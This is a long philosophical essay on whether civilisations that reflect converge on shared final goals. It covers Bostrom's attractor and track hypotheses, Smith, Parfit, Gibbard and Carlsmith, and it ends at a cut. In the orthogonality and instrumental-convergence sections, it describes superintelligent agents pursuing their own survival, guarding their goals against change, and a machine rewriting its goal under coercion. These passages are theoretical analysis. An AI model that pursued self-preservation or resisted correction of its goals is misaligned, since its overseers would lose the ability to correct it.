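# Would civilisations that reflect come to share final goals, and how could considerations not yet seen change what they do?

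## The suggestion, its terms and Bostrom's 1997 version of it

Some philosophers who study the long-term future suspect that civilisations grow more alike as they mature. The first part of the idea is that civilisations that reflect for long enough on what they want may come to want much the same things, or may end up in one of a few stable conditions. The second is that such civilisations may discover facts and arguments that nobody has noticed yet, and that these may strongly shape what they do to reach their goals. "Civilisation" here covers humanity, its descendants and any others that exist elsewhere.

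The claims about goals and means are independent. Two doctors can both want a patient to live and still disagree about whether to operate. Similarly, every civilisation could share one goal while the best way to achieve it remained unsettled for a very long time. Parties with different goals may also seek the same means, as when a monastery and a mining company bid for the same mountain.

The unsigned working draft *Should we expect moral convergence?* gives a practical reason to care about the claim about goals. If civilisations that avoid disaster have roughly an even chance of arriving at the right values, people alive now should mainly keep civilisation going and leave the rest to their descendants. If the chance is one in a billion, survival alone achieves very little, and it becomes much more plausible that people should try to influence which values win. Whether the claim is true also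 affects how bad human extinction would be, since another intelligent species might evolve afterwards and, under convergence, might do about as well as humans would have.

### The terms

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. If someone saves money to travel, and travels simply because she loves it, saving is an instrumental goal and travel is a final one. An instrumental consideration is a fact or argument about which means best serve given final goals, such as news that her currency is about to collapse. Such a consideration is crucial if it would reverse or greatly change her plan.

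Reflection means revising one's goals by learning facts, removing inconsistencies and weighing arguments. A man who cares about the suffering of dogs and learns that pigs suffer in much the same way may find no good reason to leave pigs out. His idealised values, which some writers call his extrapolated volition, are what he would care about after a great deal of reflection under good conditions. Convergence happens when different starting points lead to the same or nearly the same final goals.

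An attractor is a state that many different histories lead towards and that is stable once reached. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl, for example, ends up at the bottom. Path dependence means that the end state depends on early conditions. Which side of the road a country drives on depends a lot on what its drivers did when there were few of them. Lock-in is the point at which change becomes practically impossible. A system can have both attractors and path dependence. In a tray with two hollows, every marble ends up at the bottom of one of them, and its starting point determines which.

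In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan defines moral realism as the view that there are objective moral facts. For a realist, slavery was wrong even where everyone approved of it. Moral anti-realists deny that there are such facts, and the anti-realists most relevant here think that value depends on what someone values or would value after reflection. Convergence would rule out what Hassan calls fundamental moral disagreement, which is disagreement that would persist even if all parties were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts.

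The existence of a moral truth would not be enough to ensure that intelligent civilisations find it and follow it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that two further things would have to hold. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. Without the second condition, a civilisation could know what is right and not care. Häggström calls these three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He notes that philosophers dispute each of them, and he is sceptical of the combination himself.

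Anti-realism does not rule out convergence either, since minds might be similar enough for reflection to lead them to the same final goals. The distinction between moral realism and anti-realism may also not be sharp. Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, proposes that a society's moral norms are the rules that would govern its praise and blame if people's attitudes were slightly idealised, for instance by correcting plain factual errors. He thinks that if there are well-defined facts about what those rules would be, moral realism is true on some definitions of the term and false on others.

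### Three routes to similar behaviour

Civilisations that are far apart might all come to behave in the same way because each began with its own goals, thought them over and arrived at the same ones. The claim about goals concerns this kind of convergence.

Selection could have produced agreement on final goals without anybody changing their mind. Groups that wanted other things may have died out, lost power or stayed at home, leaving only one sort. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Civilizational filters and the Fermi paradox* describes a version of this for space, in which value systems that more often lead to extinction, collapse or stagnation end up with less power than those that lead to colonisation. Anders Sandberg (1997) gave a more modest version in a mailing-list message, *Re: Anders Sandberg's Value System*. He observed that almost all ethical systems in use recommend kindness and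 that practically none approves of killing or stealing. He attributed this to the co-evolution of ideas and societies, perhaps with some biology mixed in. If he was right, the overlap between today's moral codes is poor evidence about what reflection does.

The remaining route is trade, which doesn't require the parties to share final goals. Two founders of a hospital, one who wants to save lives and one who wants to save souls, may run it together for decades without ever agreeing on its purpose. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse therefore treat compromise between groups with different moral views as a separate way to a good future.

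Bargaining or coercion can even change final goals. Häggström imagines a machine that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, and a stronger machine that kidnaps it and cares about ecosystems. The kidnapper promises to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to smash the captive and destroy every paperclip it meets if it refuses. The captive works out that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. The two machines now share a final goal, though neither has learned anything about what is worth wanting.

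The three routes could look identical from a distance, but they support different predictions. An arrangement that rests on a bargain may end when the balance of power shifts. Selection favours goals that help their holders survive and spread, and those goals need not be good. *Should we expect moral convergence?* uses the term "power convergence" for the bad outcome, in which many civilisations end up with preferences that are suited to something like economic power, technological power or population size, and are roughly unrelated to the correct preferences.

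### Bostrom's convergence thesis

On 1 February 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, sent a short essay, *Attractors and Values* (Bostrom 1997), to an internet mailing list. He starts by observing that a statement about the future can be interesting without being specific. For example, one can claim that all advanced civilisations approach some common state without saying what that state is. This claim can be made a little more exact by picturing a space in which each point is a possible complete state of a civilisation, so that a civilisation's history is a line through the space. The convergence thesis is that the lines of possible civilisations tend to draw together over time.

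Bostrom calls this unsatisfactory, and he spends much of the essay on what a better version would have to specify. The "possible" civilisations might be all those that the laws of physics allow, but he finds it more fruitful to count only those that fit everything we know about our own. The thesis is then that almost every reasonably probable version of humanity meets a similar fate, however the unknown details turn out. He also offers a variant for all sufficiently advanced civilisations, human or not, in which they become more and more similar in most important respects as they advance further. This variant comes closest to the suggestion about reflecting civilisations in general.

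Another version is about choice. Perhaps all the civilisations we could turn ours into would share a similar fate, in which case we would be powerless to change the world in the long run. This depends greatly on who "we" are. All living humans, acting together, could easily have a society without crime, but you and I could not bring one about by ourselves. So a future may be fixed for any individual even though humanity as a whole could change it, and a claim of inevitability is close to meaningless unless we specify the agents. Bostrom leaves open how long the long term is and how similar the fates have to be.

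All these versions are about the outcomes civilisations reach, and only indirectly about what they want. Civilisations that all destroyed themselves would have converged in this sense, even if they had wanted different things.

### Two religions and the track hypothesis

The main alternative Bostrom considers is that histories divide into a small number of clusters, with convergence inside each. He illustrates this with an example he calls ludicrous. In it, one of two religions, A or B, emerges in every civilisation similar to ours, with roughly equal probability. Whichever emerges gives its followers such zeal, cohesion and adaptability that it comes to dominate the surrounding culture. It then uses new technologies, such as drugs and electrodes, to hold its followers and win converts. Greater strength lets it improve its strategy, which makes it stronger again, until it controls the planet.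 Finally, it turns as much of the cosmos as it can into whatever it values most, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of inscriptions in praise of the deity.

To describe the result, Bostrom classifies universes by the artefacts they contain, so that two universes are in the same state if and only if their artefacts are identical. In the story, the space of these states has two attractors, dominion of A and dominion of B. He defines a track as a course of development that a civilisation, once started along it, is unlikely to leave without a major outside event. The track hypothesis is that civilisations roughly comparable to present humanity have only one track, or a small number of tracks, ahead of them.

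Reflection plays no part in this example. The religions prevail through selection and persist through lock-in, and chance or early history determines which one a given planet gets. The example shows that a few attractors could exist, but it doesn't support the idea that reflection leads to them.

Bostrom gives a different argument for the track hypothesis, which he presents as an outline of some fragments of a case that would need a book. Progress in science, technology and economic organisation increases our power. Better thinking, whether from artificial intelligence or from improvements in science and education, increases our understanding of what using that power would bring about. Power and understanding together make us better at making reality match our desires. But our desires are part of reality too, so we should become able to reshape them according to our higher-order desires,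 or desires about what to desire (a smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes has one). As this continues, the desires at the top of the hierarchy increasingly determine the outcome. If large numbers of influential agents genuinely hold only a few highest-level desires, there may be only a few attractors. If the approach to each attractor is also fairly uniform, there are tracks.

The claim that there are "only a few" basic values needs the most support. Bostrom's reason for it is that many ordinary wants turn out on inspection to be wants for something more basic. People presumably value golf because it is fun, he argues, and he sees no reason to suppose that they would insist on golf if direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres gave them far more fun with no ill effects. This seems too quick. Some golfers would surely reply that they want to play well, not just to feel that they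 are playing well. If they still said so after reflection, golf would not reduce to pleasure and the list of basic values would be longer than it looked.

In July of the same year, Bostrom (1997) wrote in *Re: After the Singularity* that one could argue that the desires that count are those of a narrower group, the influential people in the society that first develops a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human's). Their higher-order desires would determine all later development in a sphere growing outwards from the Earth. That would be lock-in, and also strong path dependence, because if a different society developed superintelligence first, different desires could determine what followed.

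### Six candidate end states

Bostrom closes the essay with six possible basic goals or values, which he says come "out of the hat":

- Hedonism: the greatest total pleasure.
- "Humanism": the average of present human meta-desires, that is, of what people now desire to desire.
- "Spiritualism": maximal or pure consciousness, religious experience, deep and wonderful experiences.
- "Darwinism": maximal reproduction.
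- "Pragmatism": maximal practical utility, such as safety and computing power.
- Nihilism: annihilation, whether voluntary or involuntary.

Bostrom's list mixes goals with outcomes. He says that involuntary annihilation is not a value, but includes it because it is a plausible track. "Humanism" is also odd, because it is a rule of averaging the inhabitants' own meta-desires. Hedonism would require much the same thing on any planet, but two civilisations with different inhabitants could both follow humanism faithfully and build worlds with nothing in common.

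"Pragmatism" is the strangest entry. Safety and computing power are standard examples of means, worth having for what one can do with them. A civilisation that ended up with pragmatism would have turned instrumental goods into its final goal. Bostrom later described a psychological process by which this could happen, which he called "intrinsification", in which a thing that reliably predicts later reward may eventually be valued for its own sake. He mainly had moral motives in mind, but he says that other final values might develop in the same way. Money is the familiar example. If a whole civilisation came to value resources as a miser values money, an outside observer would have trouble noticing, since for a long time it would look just like a civilisation gathering resources to use later.

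The six labels cover more than six end states, however, because very advanced technology magnifies small differences in values, according to *Should we expect moral convergence?*. Hedonistic utilitarians want to maximise pleasure, and preference utilitarians want to maximise the satisfaction of preferences. The two theories often give the same practical advice today, but the best possible universe under one would be very different from the best possible universe under the other. The same goes for views that count digital minds and views that count only biological humans. The list also leaves out goals that involve no large construction project, such as one Sandberg raised in an exchange that appears in Bostrom's *Re: Re: Goo prophylaxis* (1997). Bostrom had described a superintelligence that organises as much matter as possible into the forms it values most, and Sandberg asked what would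 happen if it regarded "natural" or "unchanged" systems as good.

### Any goal with any intelligence, and the same means for most goals

Fifteen years later Bostrom published two theses about artificial agents that bear on both halves of the suggestion. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligent machine might have no final goal except to calculate the decimals of pi. He adds that the thesis could be true even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, because an agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever ability is needed to understand those facts.

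This is compatible with the 1997 argument, although the two seem to conflict at first. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* narrows the thesis to a claim about which agents can exist, leaving aside goals that are too complex to use or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. It expressly makes no claim about how goals change over time, which is the subject of the track hypothesis. An agent could be held to almost any final goal even if most agents, left to change, would come to share the same ones.

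Armstrong separately argues against convergence among the machines that humans might build. Designers who have a goal want their creation to keep it. If they suspected that every superintelligence drifted towards some other goal, they would try everything they could to prevent it. Anyone who believes in convergence must therefore claim that even designers who know about the danger would always fail to prevent it. He also asks why errors in passing on a goal should narrow the range of results, when they might just as easily widen it.

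This argument depends on an agent that knows its final goal and guards it, so it carries over to civilisations only as far as they do the same. Bostrom argues that agents generally have reason to guard their present final goals because they are more likely to achieve them if they still have them later. Häggström gives the example of a paperclip maximiser that considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It would judge the switch by its effect on the number of paperclips, and switching would usually mean fewer. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such a machine could not see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final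 goals are possible, and the Moral Realism Tall Order would undermine that assumption.

Humans look much more like the machine with the escape clause. Bostrom says that we often seem happy to let our final goals drift, perhaps because we do not know precisely what they are. He also lists reasons why even a calculating agent may change its goals, for instance to win the trust of trading partners, or because it has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Reflection could therefore change what a civilisation of such people wants. Neither the orthogonality thesis nor the argument from guarding shows whether such changes would lead different civilisations to share final goals.

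Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will probably all pursue their own survival, the preservation of their goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, because these are useful for almost any final goal. Civilisations might therefore behave alike for a long time even if reflection, selection and trade had not changed their goals. Bostrom had touched on this in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), where he guessed that much of the understanding we need does not depend on which long-term goals we adopt.

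In the 2012 paper, Bostrom also says that unseen considerations could change what civilisations do. An agent that cannot rule out the existence of other powerful agents, he writes, faces strategic considerations that "we do not currently fully comprehend" and that may importantly qualify his examples. In a footnote he suggests that a superintelligence might think it likely that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, which would give it reasons to act that depend on what kind of simulation it thinks it is in. Shared means are the better-understood part of the subject, but Bostrom warns that a list of them does not make behaviour easy to predict, because a very intelligent agent may find ways of pursuing them that have not occurred to us.

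### Does a civilisation have to settle?

Häggström treats an agent's final goal as a point in the space of all possible goals, and its revisions as a path through that space. One can then compare the possibilities by asking how many points such paths could converge on. He credits the idea to Armstrong and applies it to superintelligent machines, but it fits civilisations just as well.

| Points on which paths can converge | What happens to goals | Related view |
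|---|---|---|
| None | They never settle | Endless change |
| One | All paths end at the same goal | Moral Realism Tall Order |
| Several | Paths end at one of a limited set, and the start matters | Track hypothesis |
| Most of the space | Almost any goal can be a resting place | Orthogonality thesis |

Bostrom's 1997 argument needs one point or a few. The most direct challenge to it is the top row, and Tobias Baumann (2020), in *Chaos theory, attractors and longtermism*, gives reasons to take that row seriously. He describes the state of the world at time *t* by three quantities, *s*(*t*) = (*p*, *c*, *a*). The first, *p*, is a list of the shares of power that different value systems hold, and the shares add up to 1. The second, *c*, measures how far those value systems cooperate, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for perfect compromise. The third, *a*, is the level of technology, where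 0 amounts to extinction and 1 means that every physically possible technology is available. A rule *f* gives the change from one moment to the next:

*s*(*t* + 1) = *s*(*t*) + *f*(*s*(*t*))

The world has settled when *f*(*s*) = 0, so that nothing changes any more. But a system like this may instead cycle for ever, follow some more complicated pattern or show no regularity at all. Baumann doubts that technology would go up and down in cycles, but finds it less implausible that values would. An austere age could breed a taste for luxury, which could then breed a taste for austerity. Even where attractors exist, they draw in only the histories that start within their reach, and the actual world's single starting point may lie outside the reach of all of them. Baumann gives biological evolution as a cautionary example, because billions of years have not brought the distribution of plants and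 animals to a stable equilibrium, although some species have changed very little.

Baumann himself mentions a serious reply, which is that a stable state lasts and drift does not, so over millions or billions of years a civilisation will probably fall into a stable state. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a drifting civilisation has one chance in a thousand per century of entering a state it can never leave, the probability that it is still drifting after a million years is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. The reply fails if no such state exists for values, or if the chance of entering one shrinks quickly enough over time. Baumann notes that a world under one value system stays fixed only if that system can preserve its goals, which may be hard, and that some value systems might favour continuing change. He also finds it hard to see how a lock-in of values could happen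 in the foreseeable future. The growing power over our own desires that Bostrom describes would provide a means of fixing them in place, but a culture that prized novelty could use the same power to keep changing.

So on very long timescales settling looks more likely than not, though far from certain, and extinction is one of the ways to settle. The case for shared goals is weaker. The falling-in argument works equally well with five attractors or five billion, so it doesn't show whether two civilisations would fall into the same one. Baumann's *p* reveals a further gap in the 1997 argument. Suppose that only two highest-level desires survive. If one side takes everything, there are two possible end states. If the sides can share power stably, there is a continuum of end states, because each split, such as 50–50 or 70–30, is a different one. Few desires therefore yield few attractors only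 if the winner takes all or some force pushes every split towards the same compromise. Reflection might be such a force if it brought people's highest-level desires together, but apart from the golfer Bostrom gives no argument that it does.

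## Whether fully rational people would want the same things

Bostrom's 1997 argument needed something to bring people's highest-level desires together, and moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether reason does this. They mostly had individuals in mind, but if two perfect reasoners could disagree for ever about what is worth wanting, so could two civilisations of perfect reasoners.

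Doubt that fully rational people would want the same things goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. On a Humean view, reasoning can show you how to get what you want and that two of your wants conflict, but it can't make you want something unconnected to anything you wanted before. Two people who begin with different desires may therefore reason without mistakes and still want different things.

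### Smith's convergence requirement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that the Humean view leaves out part of what we mean by a reason. He separated motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, from normative reasons, which justify the action. Greed may explain why a man robbed a bank, but it doesn't justify the robbery. Smith thought normative reasons depend on what we would want if we were fully rational.

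Smith took most of his account of full rationality from the philosopher Bernard Williams. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) sets out the conditions. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has every relevant true one, and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options vividly and making no mistakes about means. Smith added that she must be free of depression and apathy, and must care whether her desires are coherent and justified. None of these conditions requires her to want any particular thing. If one did, convergence would be true by definition and of little interest.

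Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, restates the argument. Together with the passages that Sobel quotes from the book, it comes to this:

1. A normative reason for doing something is a feature of the outcome that makes the outcome desirable for its own sake.
2. An outcome is desirable if we would want it once our desires could withstand all reasoned criticism, which is to say if we were fully rational.
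3. When two people argue about whether there is a reason to do something, they are arguing about the same thing. If "a reason" meant "a reason for me" whenever anyone used it, they would be talking past each other.
4. If what fully rational people wanted depended on what each of them happened to want at the start, their desires would be arbitrary, and arbitrary desires cannot justify anything.
5. So there are normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances.

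Smith required convergence among all possible beings whose desires survive criticism, including any alien civilisation as well as ours. Agreement among everyone who actually exists would not be enough. Suppose that all of them, after ideal reflection, wanted only as much pleasure in the world as possible. People in some other possible world might want only something else, and the moral facts there would be different.

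The fifth step states a condition without predicting that it will be met, so one could accept the whole argument and conclude that there are no normative reasons. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, because if rational agents failed to agree, he would have no reason to avoid pain or to choose an ice cream he likes over one he finds disgusting.

Sobel also rejects the third and fourth steps. Two Humeans can argue about whether Anna has a reason to move to Lisbon, because both are talking about what Anna would want after proper deliberation. That question has a right answer, as does the question of what red wine does to the body. As for arbitrariness, Sobel sees nothing confused in thinking that his own optional projects give reasons to him and not to other people. Smith assumed the opposite without arguing for it.

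These replies convincingly undermine the claim that reasons require convergence. They leave open whether rational people would in fact converge, which is the question that matters for the long-term future.

### How much would have to match

Almost any two people want the same thing if we describe what they want loosely enough. Sobel gives the example of two people who both want to hear music, which is a much weaker match than both wanting to hear the same Rolling Stones album very loud. He observes that perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life, but such thin agreement would not amount to agreement about morality. Thick agreement, on objects described in detail, would be interesting and very surprising.

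Matters of taste are an obvious difficulty, since nobody expects ideal reflection to make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith responded by counting a person's tastes as part of her circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar if he preferred wine. He and a wine drinker then agree about what to do in each set of circumstances, although they order different drinks.

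This works only for preferences that people are happy to treat as tastes. Sobel borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it. He also wanted not to be cruel, even if he came to want to be, which made his opposition to cruelty an ideal rather than a taste. Full convergence would require rational agents to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and to share all the ideals. Some ideals aren't moral. A person can be determined to dress well however she later feels about it, and think no worse of people who don't. Similarly, a civilisation could hold staying biological or living on planets as an ideal without thinking that others were making a mistake. For Smith to be right, reflection would have to remove such ideals or show that reason requires them.

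Convergence in Smith's sense might not bring harmony, because he wanted agents to share desires with the same first-person content. If you and I each want the larger slice of cake for ourselves, our desires match in this sense, and we will fight over the cake. If we both want you to have the larger slice, we want the same state of the world, but our desires don't match, because only you want the slice for yourself. *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (2024) examines a related tension in Smith's book, in which he also accepts reasons that differ between agents, such as a parent's special reasons to care for her own child. Two civilisations that each wanted the galaxy for their own descendants would have converged in this first-person sense, but they would be rivals.

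### Why Smith expected agreement

Smith was optimistic mainly because he thought moral argument tends to produce agreement. He thought the best explanation was that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that they can reach by reasoning alone. He added that we overlook how much we already agree, that argument helped to end past disputes that had seemed as hard to resolve as today's, and that some present disagreement clearly comes from bad reasoning.

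Smith uses a rule of coherence to explain how argument would change desires as well as opinions. Someone who believes that an outcome is desirable but doesn't want it is incoherent. As reasoners improve, they give up unsupported beliefs about what is desirable, and their desires change to match. Smith expected this to happen more often as religious thinking declined and people got better at critical thinking.

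Sobel replies that much past agreement had other causes. Many of the arguments that won were factually or logically poor, or were addressed to people in no position to object. Often the two sides already shared a moral vocabulary and an upbringing, or the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument. History would support Smith only if there were a series of cases in which facts and logic led radically different cultures to converge. Smith also agreed with Derek Parfit's 1984 remark that belief in God had prevented the free development of moral reasoning. Sobel points out that this undermines the historical evidence, since so much past agreement rested on religious authority.

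Sobel concludes that Smith gave no good reason to expect extensive agreement among rational agents, but none of this shows that they would disagree.

Smith has since given up this part of the book. In the 2024 paper he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each brings his principles and his judgements about cases into balance, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Each considers the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon does not. If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of these two must have relied on a bad premise. But we can't say which without already knowing what is desirable, and the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to tell us that. Smith had tried to disqualify reasoners guilty of group-think or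 intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he could not define those faults without assuming what ideal reasoners would conclude.

### Parfit's convergence claim

Parfit made a similar prediction about beliefs in *On What Matters* (2011). He claimed that nearly all of us would have similar normative beliefs if we knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same concepts, understood and carefully reflected on the arguments, and were free of distorting influences.

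Smith thought there could be reasons only if fully rational people would converge, whereas Parfit needed convergence to defend our claim to know moral truths. Parfit was a moral realist who thought that we recognise some truths about what matters by thinking, much as we recognise mathematical truths. If careful people would still disagree deeply under ideal conditions, at least one side's intuitions would be misleading it, and neither side would have much reason to be confident that the other was at fault.

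The claim is weakest in its condition about distorting influences. Parfit examined at length the apparent dissent of Friedrich Nietzsche, who praised suffering, and argued that it would not survive ideal conditions. Each explanation of this sort may be correct. But if we count a thinker's refusal to agree as evidence that his thinking is distorted, no amount of disagreement could refute the claim. Smith faced the same problem with arrogance and group-think.

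Even if correct, Parfit's prediction would also not be enough for shared final goals. It concerns beliefs, and he allowed that people can believe they have a reason to do something without wanting to do it. He also predicted only that their beliefs would be similar, and technology would magnify the remaining differences.

### A coherent Caligula

A case from Gibbard tests Smith's view more directly. He imagined an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor with a reputation for sadism, whose only final goal is to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows all the facts, including exactly how torture feels to his victims, makes no mistakes about how to achieve his goal, and has no conflicting desires. The conditions for full rationality don't exclude him, because they concern only information and coherence. If he is possible, then fully rational agents do not all converge on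 the same final goals.

A defender of convergence can say that Caligula must be missing something. Parfit tried to show that a desire can be irrational in itself. He imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. This man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, since the day of the week has no bearing on how bad agony is.

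Sharon Street answered him in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts her observation that it matters what the man wants when Tuesday comes. If his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the operation he arranged, his earlier and later selves are in conflict. That conflict would explain why his attitude looks mad, and the explanation doesn't appeal to the nature of agony. If he doesn't mind the pain on Tuesday either, the conflict disappears, but then it's much less clear that he is making a mistake. Street thinks that what matters to a creature is contingent and depends on the values it starts from. She accepts that a truly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture, though the rest of us would still have every reason to stop him.

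The case refutes convergence among all possible agents only if rationality is nothing more than coherent information-gathering and planning, which Parfit denied. It also doesn't show how common such minds are. Evolution is unlikely to produce many creatures who want only for others to suffer, since they would be bad at raising young and living with others. But even in a galaxy with no such creatures, a great many civilisations could still have different ideals.

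David Lewis had allowed for either outcome in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). In his theory, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value a thing is to desire to desire it, so values are much like the higher-order desires in Bostrom's essay. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. To find out whether solitude is a value, for instance, you would imagine a solitary life in full detail, including the tedium, and see whether you wanted to want it.

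On Lewis's theory, what counts as a value depends on who "we" are. If all human beings are disposed alike, we share our values, but if not, what is a value for one population may not be a value for another. Lewis treated this as a question of fact and did not claim to know the answer. He conceded that nothing of this kind would perfectly deserve the name "value" if a value had to have a hold on every possible being, but he was content to use the word loosely. His former colleague Smith built a similar theory on which there are reasons only if fully rational people would converge in what they want, whereas Lewis's theory does not require convergence.

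### Which kind of reflection?

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that ideal reflection would lead a given person to a single result. Carlsmith (2021) questions this in *On the limits of idealized values*. He had been sympathetic to the view that a person's idealised values determine what is valuable for her. But there are many ways to idealise someone, and they may produce different values.

Giving a person all the information seems the most neutral way to idealise their values. Joe Carlsmith imagines a "galaxy Joe", a fully informed descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This world probably isn't conscious, and galaxy Joe can't explain its appeal to the original Joe. The original Joe is inclined to create a field of happy puppies instead, which galaxy Joe warns would be a terrible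 mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that the original Joe can't, or he may have become so alien that his opinion should carry no weight.

The order in which people receive information could also affect what they end up wanting. Carlsmith considers a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading it would be an insight or a kind of brainwashing, and knowing every fact about its effects doesn't answer that question. Full information also doesn't settle how people should resolve conflicts among the things they already want for their own sake.

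One could let each person choose the procedure for reflection she now favours. However, most people have no settled plan for revising their values, and their views about how to reflect may conflict as much as their other views do. This approach also means that she cannot be wrong about how to reflect, and it gives her views about reflection authority over everything else she cares about. Yet someone who loves a particular place might reasonably reject a method of reflection because it would make her stop loving that place.

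Choosing the procedure that one's idealised self would choose is circular. Carlsmith compares it to picking a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. Many procedures would also produce people who approve of them. For example, if you brainwashed a man into caring only about paperclips, you could easily make him grateful for it too.

Carlsmith extends the thought experiment to a whole civilisation. He imagines a ghostly version of himself that leaves the world, makes copies of itself, brings in other people, experiments with new kinds of minds and eventually reports what it values. He says he would admire much of what these ghosts did and would at first be inclined to defer to them. But he doubts the exercise picks out a single answer, because civilisations that began in very similar ways might still diverge. He thinks choosing which civilisation to trust must be partly a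 matter of creating one's values, not just discovering them.

Carlsmith allows that a wide range of reflection procedures might lead to roughly the same conclusions, and he expects at least some overlap. He thinks few plausible versions of himself would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so both would still be mistakes for him. But he argues that we can't assume a person's present values already contain a single answer that reflection only has to work out.

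### The same intuitions and opposite verdicts

The choice of procedure can matter even for people who start with the same intuitions. Suppose Vera and Karl are comparing three possible futures, in a case adapted from a problem Parfit made famous. A life is worth living if its welfare is above 0.

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion people at 100 | 100 billion |
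| A+ | The same 1 billion at 100, and 999 billion more at 1 | 1,099 billion |
| Z | All of the people in A+, each at 1.2 | 1,200 billion |

Both find three judgements compelling. A+ is at least as good as A, because the extra people have lives worth living and nobody is worse off. Z is better than A+, because the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally. A is better than Z, because a billion superb lives are better than a trillion drab ones. If "better than" works as it does in an ordinary ranking, the first two judgements imply that Z is better than A, which contradicts the third.

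Vera puts consistency first, so she has to give up one judgement. She chooses the third, because it is a reaction to a picture involving numbers nobody can really imagine, while the others follow from simple principles. She therefore picks Z. Karl puts fidelity to intuition first. He is surest of the third judgement and can't honestly reject the others, so he keeps all three and accepts that "better than" can run in a circle. Between A and Z, he picks A. Vera warns him that a trader could lead him round the circle and charge a small fee at every step, and Karl answers that he would notice and stop trading.

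Smith's conditions require a coherent set of desires, so they favour Vera here. But Karl can also satisfy them by giving up the first judgement instead and holding that extra drab lives make a world worse. His views are then as coherent as hers, and he still chooses A. The two know the same facts, started with the same intuitions and have both removed the contradiction. They disagree about how much a simple principle should count against a strong reaction to a case, and we would have to settle that to say which of them reflected correctly. Forethought counts such weightings among the free parameters of ethics.

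### Whether reason can supply a desire

Smith now tries to avoid disputes like this one by starting from what it is to be an agent, instead of from moral intuitions as he once did. An agent is a being that forms beliefs about means and acts to satisfy its desires. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is good at feeding off its host. Similarly, he argues, an ideal agent reliably does what it has reason to do.

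On the Humean picture this success is fragile, because an agent's later desires may conflict with its earlier ones, and other agents may get in its way. A Humean can imagine an ideal agent whose desires happen to fit with everybody else's, but can't criticise one whose desires don't. Smith therefore builds two desires into the ideal. One is that all agents should be able to learn the means to their ends and achieve those ends. The other is not to interfere when they use that ability, except where their aims require interfering with others. Every possible ideal agent would have both desires, so their desires would converge to a limited extent wherever they started.

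This is less than he claimed in 1994, and he says that he has not yet shown his conception of an ideal agent to be the best one. Caligula could accept that he is a poor agent and keep torturing people, just as a tapeworm would not change its behaviour if it learned that it was a poor parasite. Agents who accepted both desires would still have to weigh them against each other when they conflict, as they would the two moral principles that Smith (2025) derives in *The Ethics of Agency*. Reasons outside morality would still depend on what each agent happens to want. Two civilisations could therefore both help everyone and interfere with no one, yet use the remaining galaxies for entirely different purposes.

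All these arguments depend on the premise that reasons can motivate an agent independently of its starting desires. If that is true, reflection could bring very different minds to the same final goals, provided that the reasons all favour those goals. Otherwise, minds will converge only if their starting points were already alike, which is a fair hope for human beings and a much weaker one for other minds. Caligula, for example, already knows what his victims feel. For the premise to hold, something in that knowledge, or in his reasoning about it, would have to make him want to stop, and Smith has not yet identified what that is in his account of the ideal agent.

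## The convergent morality thesis: from human reflection to other minds

If reasoning alone cannot supply a final goal, convergence depends on how alike minds are to begin with. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suspects that many minds are alike enough to converge, and made the case in a 2024 forum post, *Moral ~realism*. Aldred (2024) recommends the post in *Long Reflection Reading List* as background to the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible.

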